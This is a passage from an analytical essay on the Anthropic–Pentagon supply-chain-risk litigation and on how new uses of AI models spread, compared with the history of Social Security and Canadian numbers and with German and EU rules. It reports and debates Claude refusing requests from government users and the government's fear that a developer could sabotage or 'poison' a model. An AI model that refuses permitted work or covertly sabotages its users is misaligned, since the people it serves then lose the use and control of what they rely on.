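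Civilian agencies acted within days. The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security also cut off access. Anthropic later sued the Social Security Administration along with the other agencies, but conceded that it had no evidence that the agency had taken part.

The department formally designated Anthropic on 3 March and gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk assessment, was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

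More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them. Lin suspended most of the measures on 26 March, so nobody can check the figures against what would have happened if they had stayed in force.

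### Judge Lin's ruling for the company

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic, without a trial, on all but one of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's terms had included the same restrictions for two years, and the department had not treated them as a security risk.

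Lin also held that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and let it respond before imposing the measures. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company went further than any statute allowed.

The designation that Lin reviewed rested on a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read it as applying to covert acts, not to an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the law required the department to consider less drastic measures and that it had not done so properly.

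During the lawsuit, the government stopped relying on Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The department and its cloud suppliers already tested each new version before using it.

The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for its public criticism, but Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

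### The appeals court's ruling for the government

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that Act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so the dispute was before two courts at once. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

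The 2018 Act also mentions sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, but its list ends with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that this phrase, too, implied bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains why the majority disagreed. The majority's test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and in its view "manipulate" could simply mean to arrange, operate or control skilfully, while "deny" could mean to decline to allow.

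The majority also relied on how Claude had behaved. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited, among other facts, occasions when restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

Lin had given such incidents little weight. She found that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from Claude's ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve them. In what seems to be the same military dispute, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

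The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot switch off Claude in the department's systems, but it can train the model to refuse certain requests before delivering it. Testing would reveal many of those refusals, though probably not all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The worry is reasonable, but it applies to other developers' models as well.

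Henderson thought Congress wrote the 2018 Act to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable.

### How the two rulings differ

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
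| What counts as a risk | An adversary's sabotage or subversion | Manipulation, even without a bad motive |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department saw as essential |
| Notice to Anthropic | None before the measures | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |
| Result | Designation and related orders unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

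The wording of the two laws explains only part of the courts' disagreement. Each court could be right about how its own statute defines risk. Their findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, since Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same quarrel. But Lin was also reviewing the president's order and Hegseth's announcement, which contained some of the most hostile language.

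The courts also differed in how far they deferred to the government. Lin said national security did not excuse judges from checking for retaliation. The D.C. Circuit called for "more deference" on national security assessments. It had refused to suspend the designation in April, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

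Lin's ruling does not cancel the designation under the 2018 Act, so the department can still exclude Claude. The effects may reach beyond the department, since a contractor could decide that dropping Claude altogether is easier than working out where the exclusion ends. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

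Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier injunction was also on hold while the D.C. Circuit considered its case, so neither ruling settles the dispute.

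### Who should decide

The government's argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public has no such control over a company's directors. If every supplier could add its own limits to those in the law, the armed forces would have to fight under rules that no elected body had approved. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks.

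The government also has a practical argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, objects that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under fire could hardly wait for an answer. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

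Anthropic argues that a maker knows how its product fails and may refuse to supply it for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. An essay in Lawfare adds that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

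These positions conflict less than Hegseth implied when he spoke of a veto. An elected government can choose a lawful use of AI without being entitled to a particular company's help. Anthropic's refusal would have been a veto only if no other supplier could do the job, and Hegseth had said there were plenty. His case is stronger once the department depends on a model, because it cannot then replace the model quickly and may find during an operation that the company interprets a clause differently.

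A clause allowing all lawful uses is also a weaker limit than it sounds. It would have permitted most of the SSN's official expansion, because few laws prohibited that expansion and Congress passed new ones to extend it. A department must also judge what is lawful before any court does. For example, the government began checking voters against Social Security records in 2025, and the courts are still deciding whether it may. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is strongest on this point, because a department could search millions of people's records before a court or Congress considered the practice.

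But being private does not make a developer's judgment more reliable. If Anthropic is free to refuse mass surveillance, another company is also free to refuse a use that most voters want, such as searching for fraud in defence contracts. That seems tolerable while the government has several suppliers, but much less so if it has only one.

### How other developers changed their terms

Other large developers had loosened their rules on military work before this dispute. OpenAI's public policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance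 that violated international norms.

All three changes came before Hegseth's memorandum, so it cannot have caused them. The companies may have wanted defence contracts, changed their minds about national security, or both.

The memorandum goes further than any of these revisions. A company that accepts an "any lawful use" clause permits in advance uses that neither side has thought of, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. The memorandum applies only to Defense Department contracts, so a developer that never sells to the department can ignore it. The president's order, by contrast, told every agency to stop using one company's products.

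OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to Lin's order, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that later leaked. He was criticising a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss, so his remark is weak evidence of what the deal allows. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

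### An issuer that can refuse

The Social Security Administration could advise against new uses of its number, but it took orders from the president and Congress. If it had been able to refuse, its refusal would have mattered a great deal, because nobody else issued SSNs. Anthropic could refuse and did. Its refusal keeps Claude out of the two uses, at least under the contract, but the department can turn to another developer's AI for them.

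However, the government could not simply drop Anthropic. In April, while the designation under the 2018 Act was still in force, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. Lin's order also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. A developer with a better model than its rivals therefore has some bargaining power, but may lose it when rivals catch up.

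Even Anthropic gave way somewhat under pressure, offering to give up most of its restrictions before Hegseth issued his ultimatum. When a developer gives way like this, the new use becomes authorised, and a government customer may be free to do what the developer's public policy forbids for everyone else. Government demand therefore does drive the spread of models into new uses, as it did for the SSN. But the military evidence mostly supports a forecast that developers will authorise more uses, rather than the argument from precedent, which is that models will spread into unauthorised uses.

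That would happen if a department accepted a limit and then ignored it. With Claude Gov, Anthropic had no direct way to find out.

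## Who can limit a use after release

To limit a use, someone must be able to find out about it, refuse it, or take the tool away from people who go ahead anyway. The Social Security Administration could do very little of this. AI developers can do more, though how much depends mainly on whose computers run the model.

### What the Social Security Administration could refuse

The Social Security Administration could not prohibit other organisations from using the number, but it could refuse to help them. It offered what its 1971 task force called "SSN services": issuing numbers to people who had none, checking the numbers an organisation held, correcting wrong ones and matching names to numbers. The task force advised against promoting the number as an identifier, but it wanted the agency to provide these services to public and private organisations that used the number for health, welfare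 or education.

In its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the federal Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems thought such help would spread the number needlessly. It discussed a state mental health service that wanted to use the SSN as its patient number. The task force would have let the agency help, but the committee wanted the agency to refuse because no federal law required the number for all patient records and the service could easily create its own code. The service could still have asked patients for their numbers, so a refusal would have caused it more errors and more work without stopping it.

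The agency could also decline to issue a number. From January 1996, a noncitizen without permission to work could get one if any federal, state or local law required it for a benefit or service. In October 2003 the agency narrowed this to federal requirements and state or local public assistance, according to *The Story of the Social Security Number*. The restriction affected only people who did not yet have a number.

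Once a number was in other organisations' files, the agency could do almost nothing to limit its use. It could cancel one person's number, as it did for the secretary whose card appeared in the wallets, but it could not delete the old number from anyone's records. The 1973 committee found that the agency apparently lacked the authority even to make organisations keep the number confidential when federal law required them to collect it. By 2004, 41 states and three-quarters of counties displayed SSNs in public records.

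### Control over a hosted model

OpenAI began offering GPT-3, an early general-purpose model, in 2020. While the company still required approval for each application before launch, it could ask what the application was for and reject it. Nobody ever needed similar approval from the Social Security Administration to use the Social Security number.

Prior approval has weaknesses, however. A reviewer sees a description of an application at one moment, and people can later use an approved writing tool to rank job applicants. Reviewers also have no new application to assess when someone starts a new use of a chat product by typing a sentence.

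Developers now rely mostly on publishing rules and finding violations afterwards. They can run automated classifiers over requests, restrict what an account can do, or close it. Because most conversations break no rule, most flags can be mistakes even if the classifier is rarely wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 conversations in every million break a rule, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 900 real violations and 9,990 innocent conversations, so about 11 of every 12 flags will be mistakes. The developer can reduce these mistakes by making the classifier flag less, but it will then miss more violations.

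Some violations don't show up in the conversation. Developers mostly require qualified review in medicine, law and hiring, but that review happens in a clinic or an office. A developer can see that someone asked for a treatment plan but not whether a doctor read it before the patient did.

For the same reasons, the number of banned accounts is weak evidence of how well a policy works. A developer that closes twice as many accounts as it did the year before may have become better at finding violations, or it may have had more violations or more users. Judging enforcement also requires an estimate of the violations the developer missed.

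| Power | Social Security Administration | Developer of a hosted model | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see a new use | Mainly when an organisation asked for help | Sees requests and answers, but not what people do with them | Sees nothing that happens on other people's computers |
| To refuse it | Could decline to issue or check numbers | Can reject a customer or train the model to decline | Can set licence terms and choose what to train into the model before release |
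| To withdraw the tool | Could cancel a number, but not remove it from files | Can close an account or retire the model | Can stop distributing the files, but existing copies keep working |

Claude Gov falls between the last two columns, since Anthropic never published its weights but could neither watch it nor switch it off.

### Control over open weights

Approving users does not help limit use once others have copies of the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had accepted. About a week later, copies were circulating publicly, and Meta could not recall them.

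Control over hosted models therefore matters most for uses that open-weight models cannot yet support. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. If a new use needs the best hosted model, refusals by all the leading developers might delay it by only a few months. Refusals may not delay a use at all if an older model is good enough, as one probably is for summarising job applications.

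But most people don't run large models themselves, which takes expensive hardware and some skill. They pay a company to run the model, and that company can monitor requests and close accounts even though the developer cannot. When several companies offer the same model, as with Kimi K3, one company's refusal to allow a use has little effect unless the others refuse too.

### What the issuers gained

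The Social Security Administration had little to gain from wider use of its number. It did not sell the number, and under Roosevelt's order other federal agencies only repaid its costs. It did have a modest interest in issuing numbers efficiently. In 1964 its commissioner agreed to issue them to pupils in the ninth grade and above if their schools asked, partly because numbering children in groups cost the agency less than handling their applications one at a time. But misuse cost it money. The Secretary's Advisory Committee described years of "intensive (and expensive) fieldwork" against practices such as selling wallets with sample cards.

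A developer that charges by the token earns money from forbidden uses as well as permitted ones. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, sending 200 job applications of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1.60, and receiving a 5,000-token ranking would add 20 cents. The developer would receive the same $1.80 whether or not anyone properly reviewed the ranking. Under a subscription, extra use raises the developer's costs and brings in no extra fee, but a subscriber who relies on the product for more things is more likely to keep paying.

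These sums are tiny compared with what a lawsuit or a public scandal could cost. Developers therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to police uses that alarm people than uses like the charity's, where rejected applicants may never learn what happened.

Developers have nevertheless withheld or weakened models. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released the model in stages until November. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

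Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, a step suited to open weights. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model was still far more capable than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent.

These cases show that developers sometimes give something up to prevent harm, as Anthropic also did in its dispute with the Defense Department. But the first two restrictions lasted only months, and all three concerned deliberate misuse rather than the gradual spread of a model into ordinary work that nobody had tested it for.

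### The 1973 proposal to halt the drift

Since the Social Security Administration could not stop new uses, the 1973 committee wanted Congress to stop them. It called for "a halt to the drift" towards a universal identifier, at least until the country had effective safeguards for computerised records. Its main proposal was a legal right for people to withhold their number from anyone not specifically authorised by federal statute to ask for it.

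The right would have applied against private firms as well as government. People could have sought redress if they lost a benefit for refusing to give the number, or if they gave it under protest. Organisations that had to collect the number for a federal purpose could not have used it for anything else without the person's informed consent. A hospital, for example, could have taken a patient's number for Medicare but could not have filed all its patients under their SSNs.

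Besides fearing linked records, the committee was concerned that people could use someone else's SSN to impersonate them. It once met on a Saturday in a locked government building. To get in, members had to telephone a guard, who could not see them, and give their names and SSNs to be checked against a list. The members were struck by how easily someone else could have got in with one of their numbers. Some organisations printed their employees' numbers in published rosters.

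### Section 7 and its exemptions

Congress adopted a much narrower rule in Section 7 of the Privacy Act of 1974. The section made it unlawful for any federal, state or local agency to deny someone a legal right, benefit or privilege for refusing to disclose an SSN. An agency that asked for the number also had to explain whether disclosure was mandatory, what authority it had for asking, and how it would use the number.

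An agency could still insist on the number if a federal statute required it. It could also insist if it had been running the same record system since before 1 January 1975 and a statute or regulation from before that date required the number to verify identity. The rule did not cover private organisations. For example, a county that began putting SSNs on library cards in 1975 could not turn away a reader who withheld hers. A state office whose record system had used the number to verify identity under a 1970 regulation could turn her away, and so could any department store.

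The Tax Reform Act of 1976 then permitted much of what Section 7 had prohibited. Congress mainly wanted to help states find parents who owed child support and match state tax returns with federal ones. The Act let states demand the number for purposes such as driving licences, and declared any conflicting federal law "null, void, and of no effect". Even a state agency that had not used the number before 1975 could now start using it.

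The Privacy Protection Study Commission found in 1977 that Section 7 appeared to have had little impact. Most federal agencies could cite some older authority for demanding the number. A few state and local agencies stopped using the number because they had no such authority, but the 1976 Act gave authority to most of those that still needed it. Despite the duty to explain requests, agencies' practices were also inconsistent. GAO's *Social Security Numbers* (2002) found that some protections for the number were "not uniformly in place at any level of government".

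Section 7 is a poor test of whether a strict limit would have worked. According to the Commission, Congress had intended only a moratorium on new compulsory demands, and the rule did not apply to existing systems. Two years later Congress widened the exceptions.

### Would a stricter limit have worked?

The Commission considered stronger restrictions and rejected them as "costly and cumbersome in the short run, ineffectual in the long run". Even a few refusals to provide the number would force an agency to adapt its computers, and a ban would interrupt exchanges of records that everyone wanted. Organisations would then find equally effective ways to match records. Meanwhile, the public would be arguing about the number instead of deciding who should be allowed to exchange which records.

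It recommended keeping Section 7 for government but opposed similar limits on private firms. A customer who disliked a company's request for the number could go to another company, whereas usually only one agency could issue a licence or pay a benefit.

The argument about other ways of matching records is persuasive, but it does not cover impersonation, which the committee had raised four years earlier. Limiting the number's use as proof of identity could have reduced fraud even if organisations kept linking files.

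The government's delay also strengthened the argument from cost. In 2008 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, proposed replacing the SSN on employment forms. Drake Software's *Federal Effort to Restrict Use of SSNs Found Lacking* reports that the agency withdrew the rule after critical comments, and partly because the government had not settled on an alternative identifier. An alternative would have been cheaper to introduce in 1977, when fewer systems relied on the number. Medicare's eventual switch shows that a late change was still possible once Congress ordered and paid for it.

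Customers also couldn't easily avoid giving the number by changing lenders. By 1988 financial institutions almost always asked for it on credit applications, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Social Security Number Isn't a Private Affair*.

The Commission was right, though, that a rule about one tool may not change the underlying practice. If a law forbade the housing charity to rank job applicants with one particular model, the charity could use another. A rule about how employers may reject applicants would still apply after the charity changed models.

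### Canada's five-year phase-out

Canada helps show whether the SSN's history was peculiar to the United States, because its Social Insurance Number (SIN) began in much the same way. The government introduced the SIN in 1964 for unemployment insurance and a new pension plan. Some members of Parliament feared that it would become a national numbering system, according to *Social Insurance Numbers*, a paper on regulating its use, but nobody put controls on other uses.

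As in the United States, Canada's Social Insurance Number spread further after the tax authority adopted it in 1967. Credit checkers, landlords and even video rental shops began asking for it. A government promised restrictions in 1979 but fell before it could introduce them, and several members' bills failed. The Privacy Commissioner studied the number in 1981 and found that organisations used it mainly to distinguish people with the same name. Like the American Commission, she did not recommend limiting it, because organisations could share data by other means.

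In June 1988 the Canadian government limited its own use of the Social Insurance Number (SIN). It reviewed each existing federal use, listed those it would keep and began phasing out many others over five years. Departments stopped asking for the SIN on citizenship applications and stopped using it as the main identifier for their employees. They needed legal authority to use it for a new administrative purpose, and they could not penalise anyone for withholding it unless a law or an approved programme required the number.

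The policy did much less to limit use outside the federal government. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *The Integrity of the Social Insurance Number* (2002) cites the Office's 1998 finding that the SIN had become a national identifier in practice, against the government's intentions. In a survey published in 2001, 10 per cent of businesses had used it as an employee file number, and 57 per cent of those with more than 250 employees had used it to identify staff insurance and pension files. The government rejected a law against outside use and relied on a general privacy act, which requires firms to explain why they want personal information and to obtain consent.

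Canadians now have a protection that Americans generally lack. According to the Government of Canada's *The Social Insurance Number (SIN) Code of Practice*, a business may ask for the number but may not refuse a product or service to someone who withholds it, unless a law requires the number. The code also says that many businesses still ask for it and that many do not know the rules.

A 2023 directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still confines federal government institutions to authorised uses of the SIN. The list of authorised uses is long, however, and by 2002 it included wheat marketing and a register of workers' exposure to radiation. The rule's survival also does not prove that every department has obeyed it. But Canada did end uses that were already established, whereas the American Commission had thought ending such uses too costly to be worthwhile.

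### Germany's tax number

Germany's limits came partly from its constitution. In *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), which ruled on complaints about a national census, the Federal Constitutional Court held that people have a right, in principle, to decide for themselves how their personal data is disclosed and used. The state may restrict this right only for an overriding public interest, under a clear and proportionate law with safeguards against abuse.

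The court let the census go ahead with extra safeguards but struck down provisions for comparing the answers with local registers of residents and passing individual records to other authorities. It also treated the possibility of officials connecting census data with their other files through a uniform personal identifier as a far more serious intrusion than the census itself. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, quotes this passage in its comment on a later bill, *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Identifikationsnummer*.

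When Germany later gave everyone a tax identification number, the law allowed its use only for tax. In 2020 the interior ministry proposed adding the number to 51 other registers. *Einführung einer registerübergreifenden einheitlichen Identifikationsnummer nach dem Entwurf eines Registermodernisierungsgesetzes* (2020), an analysis by the German parliament's research service, explains that authorities could then match and compare records about the same person. According to the German government's *Making digital administration more effective*, the public would benefit by no longer having to supply information that another office already had.

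The Humanistische Union objected that a label for tax files was becoming a general personal identifier. The research service pointed out that the number would not cover all of Germany's registers, of which there were at least 214. The bill also included a website where people could see which authorities had exchanged their data. The upper house approved the law despite constitutional concerns, according to *Citizen Identification Number*, a law firm's guide.

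The German number also spread, but to extend its use the government had to publish a bill, list the registers and defend the change against a constitutional right. By contrast, the American tax authority had extended the use of the Social Security number in 1961 largely by agreement with the Social Security Administration.

### A precedent chosen because it crept

People discuss the SSN because it spread, so it is a misleading guide to how often such numbers spread. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that governments created 50 single-purpose numbers and five became general identifiers. Someone who studied only the most famous of the five would think that such numbers almost always spread, when only one in ten did. A study of the SSN alone would likewise miss the United States Employment Service's numbers, which never became a general identifier.

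Canada and Germany are useful comparisons because they tried to limit the uses of their numbers, though they are not a random sample either and so can't supply the true rate. Both numbers still gained new uses, which suggests that a number held by nearly everyone attracts new uses outside the United States too. But the two governments slowed, reversed or openly debated some of that spread. The American outcome therefore owed a good deal to weak rules as well as to the number's convenience, and a forecast for AI models has to consider the rules they will face.

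### Laws that follow the data or the purpose

The 1973 committee proposed that people should be able to stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. European data protection law has a similar principle, purpose limitation. Organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The principle has exceptions, and the German research service noted that national legislatures can relax it where necessary.

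Purpose limitation can restrict a model's use because it applies to the information people put into the model. A council that collected tenants' letters to arrange repairs might break the rule if it used a model to search them for signs of benefit fraud. The rule would restrict the charity's ranking of job applicants much less, because applicants sent their details so that the charity could choose whom to employ, and it would still be using them for that. The method changed, but purpose limitation does not directly address methods.

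Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, if a company changes the intended purpose of an existing system and this makes the system high-risk, the company takes on the duties of a provider. These include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The original provider must normally cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The same rules apply to systems built on general-purpose models.

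This resembles the German rule in that a new purpose brings new legal obligations even if the tool is the same. But the organisation has to recognise that it has changed the purpose. A company that turns a writing assistant into a recruitment product will probably notice, while a personnel officer who asks for one more summary may not. The duties for the listed high-risk uses also do not apply until December 2027.

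The Act contains an exemption similar to Section 7's. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in service when its rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. Some private employers might therefore keep using an old ranking system without having to follow the rules. Canada's policy, by contrast, required departments to justify existing uses or end them.

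### Bans on particular uses

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material made with AI. Because the ban names a particular use, a provider can't avoid it by describing its product as general-purpose.

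The ban has an advantage over limits on the SSN because no hospital or tax office depends on nudification apps. By 1977, agencies could argue that the public depended on record systems built around the number. Regulators can also act against companies that sell the apps in the EU, but they will find it much harder to reach someone who runs an open-weight model at home. The ban is too new for anyone to know how well it will work.

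Three American states passed laws limiting AI therapy in 2025. The broadest, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, forbids companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada bars AI providers from presenting their systems as capable of giving mental health care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' information.

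The Illinois rule on therapists looks most like Canada's limit on federal departments. It applies to people the state already licenses, and it specifies which uses of AI they may keep and which they must give up. A therapist who ignores it could be fined and possibly lose their career, so therapists have a stronger reason to comply than most adopters of the SSN had.

The three laws restrict general chat products much less. A company can say its product is not therapy, as Anthropic and OpenAI already say about medical care, while people keep talking to it about their panic attacks and marriages. A state can fine a company for advertising an AI therapist, but to apply the law to a general chat product, it would have to decide when an ordinary conversation about feeling low becomes treatment.
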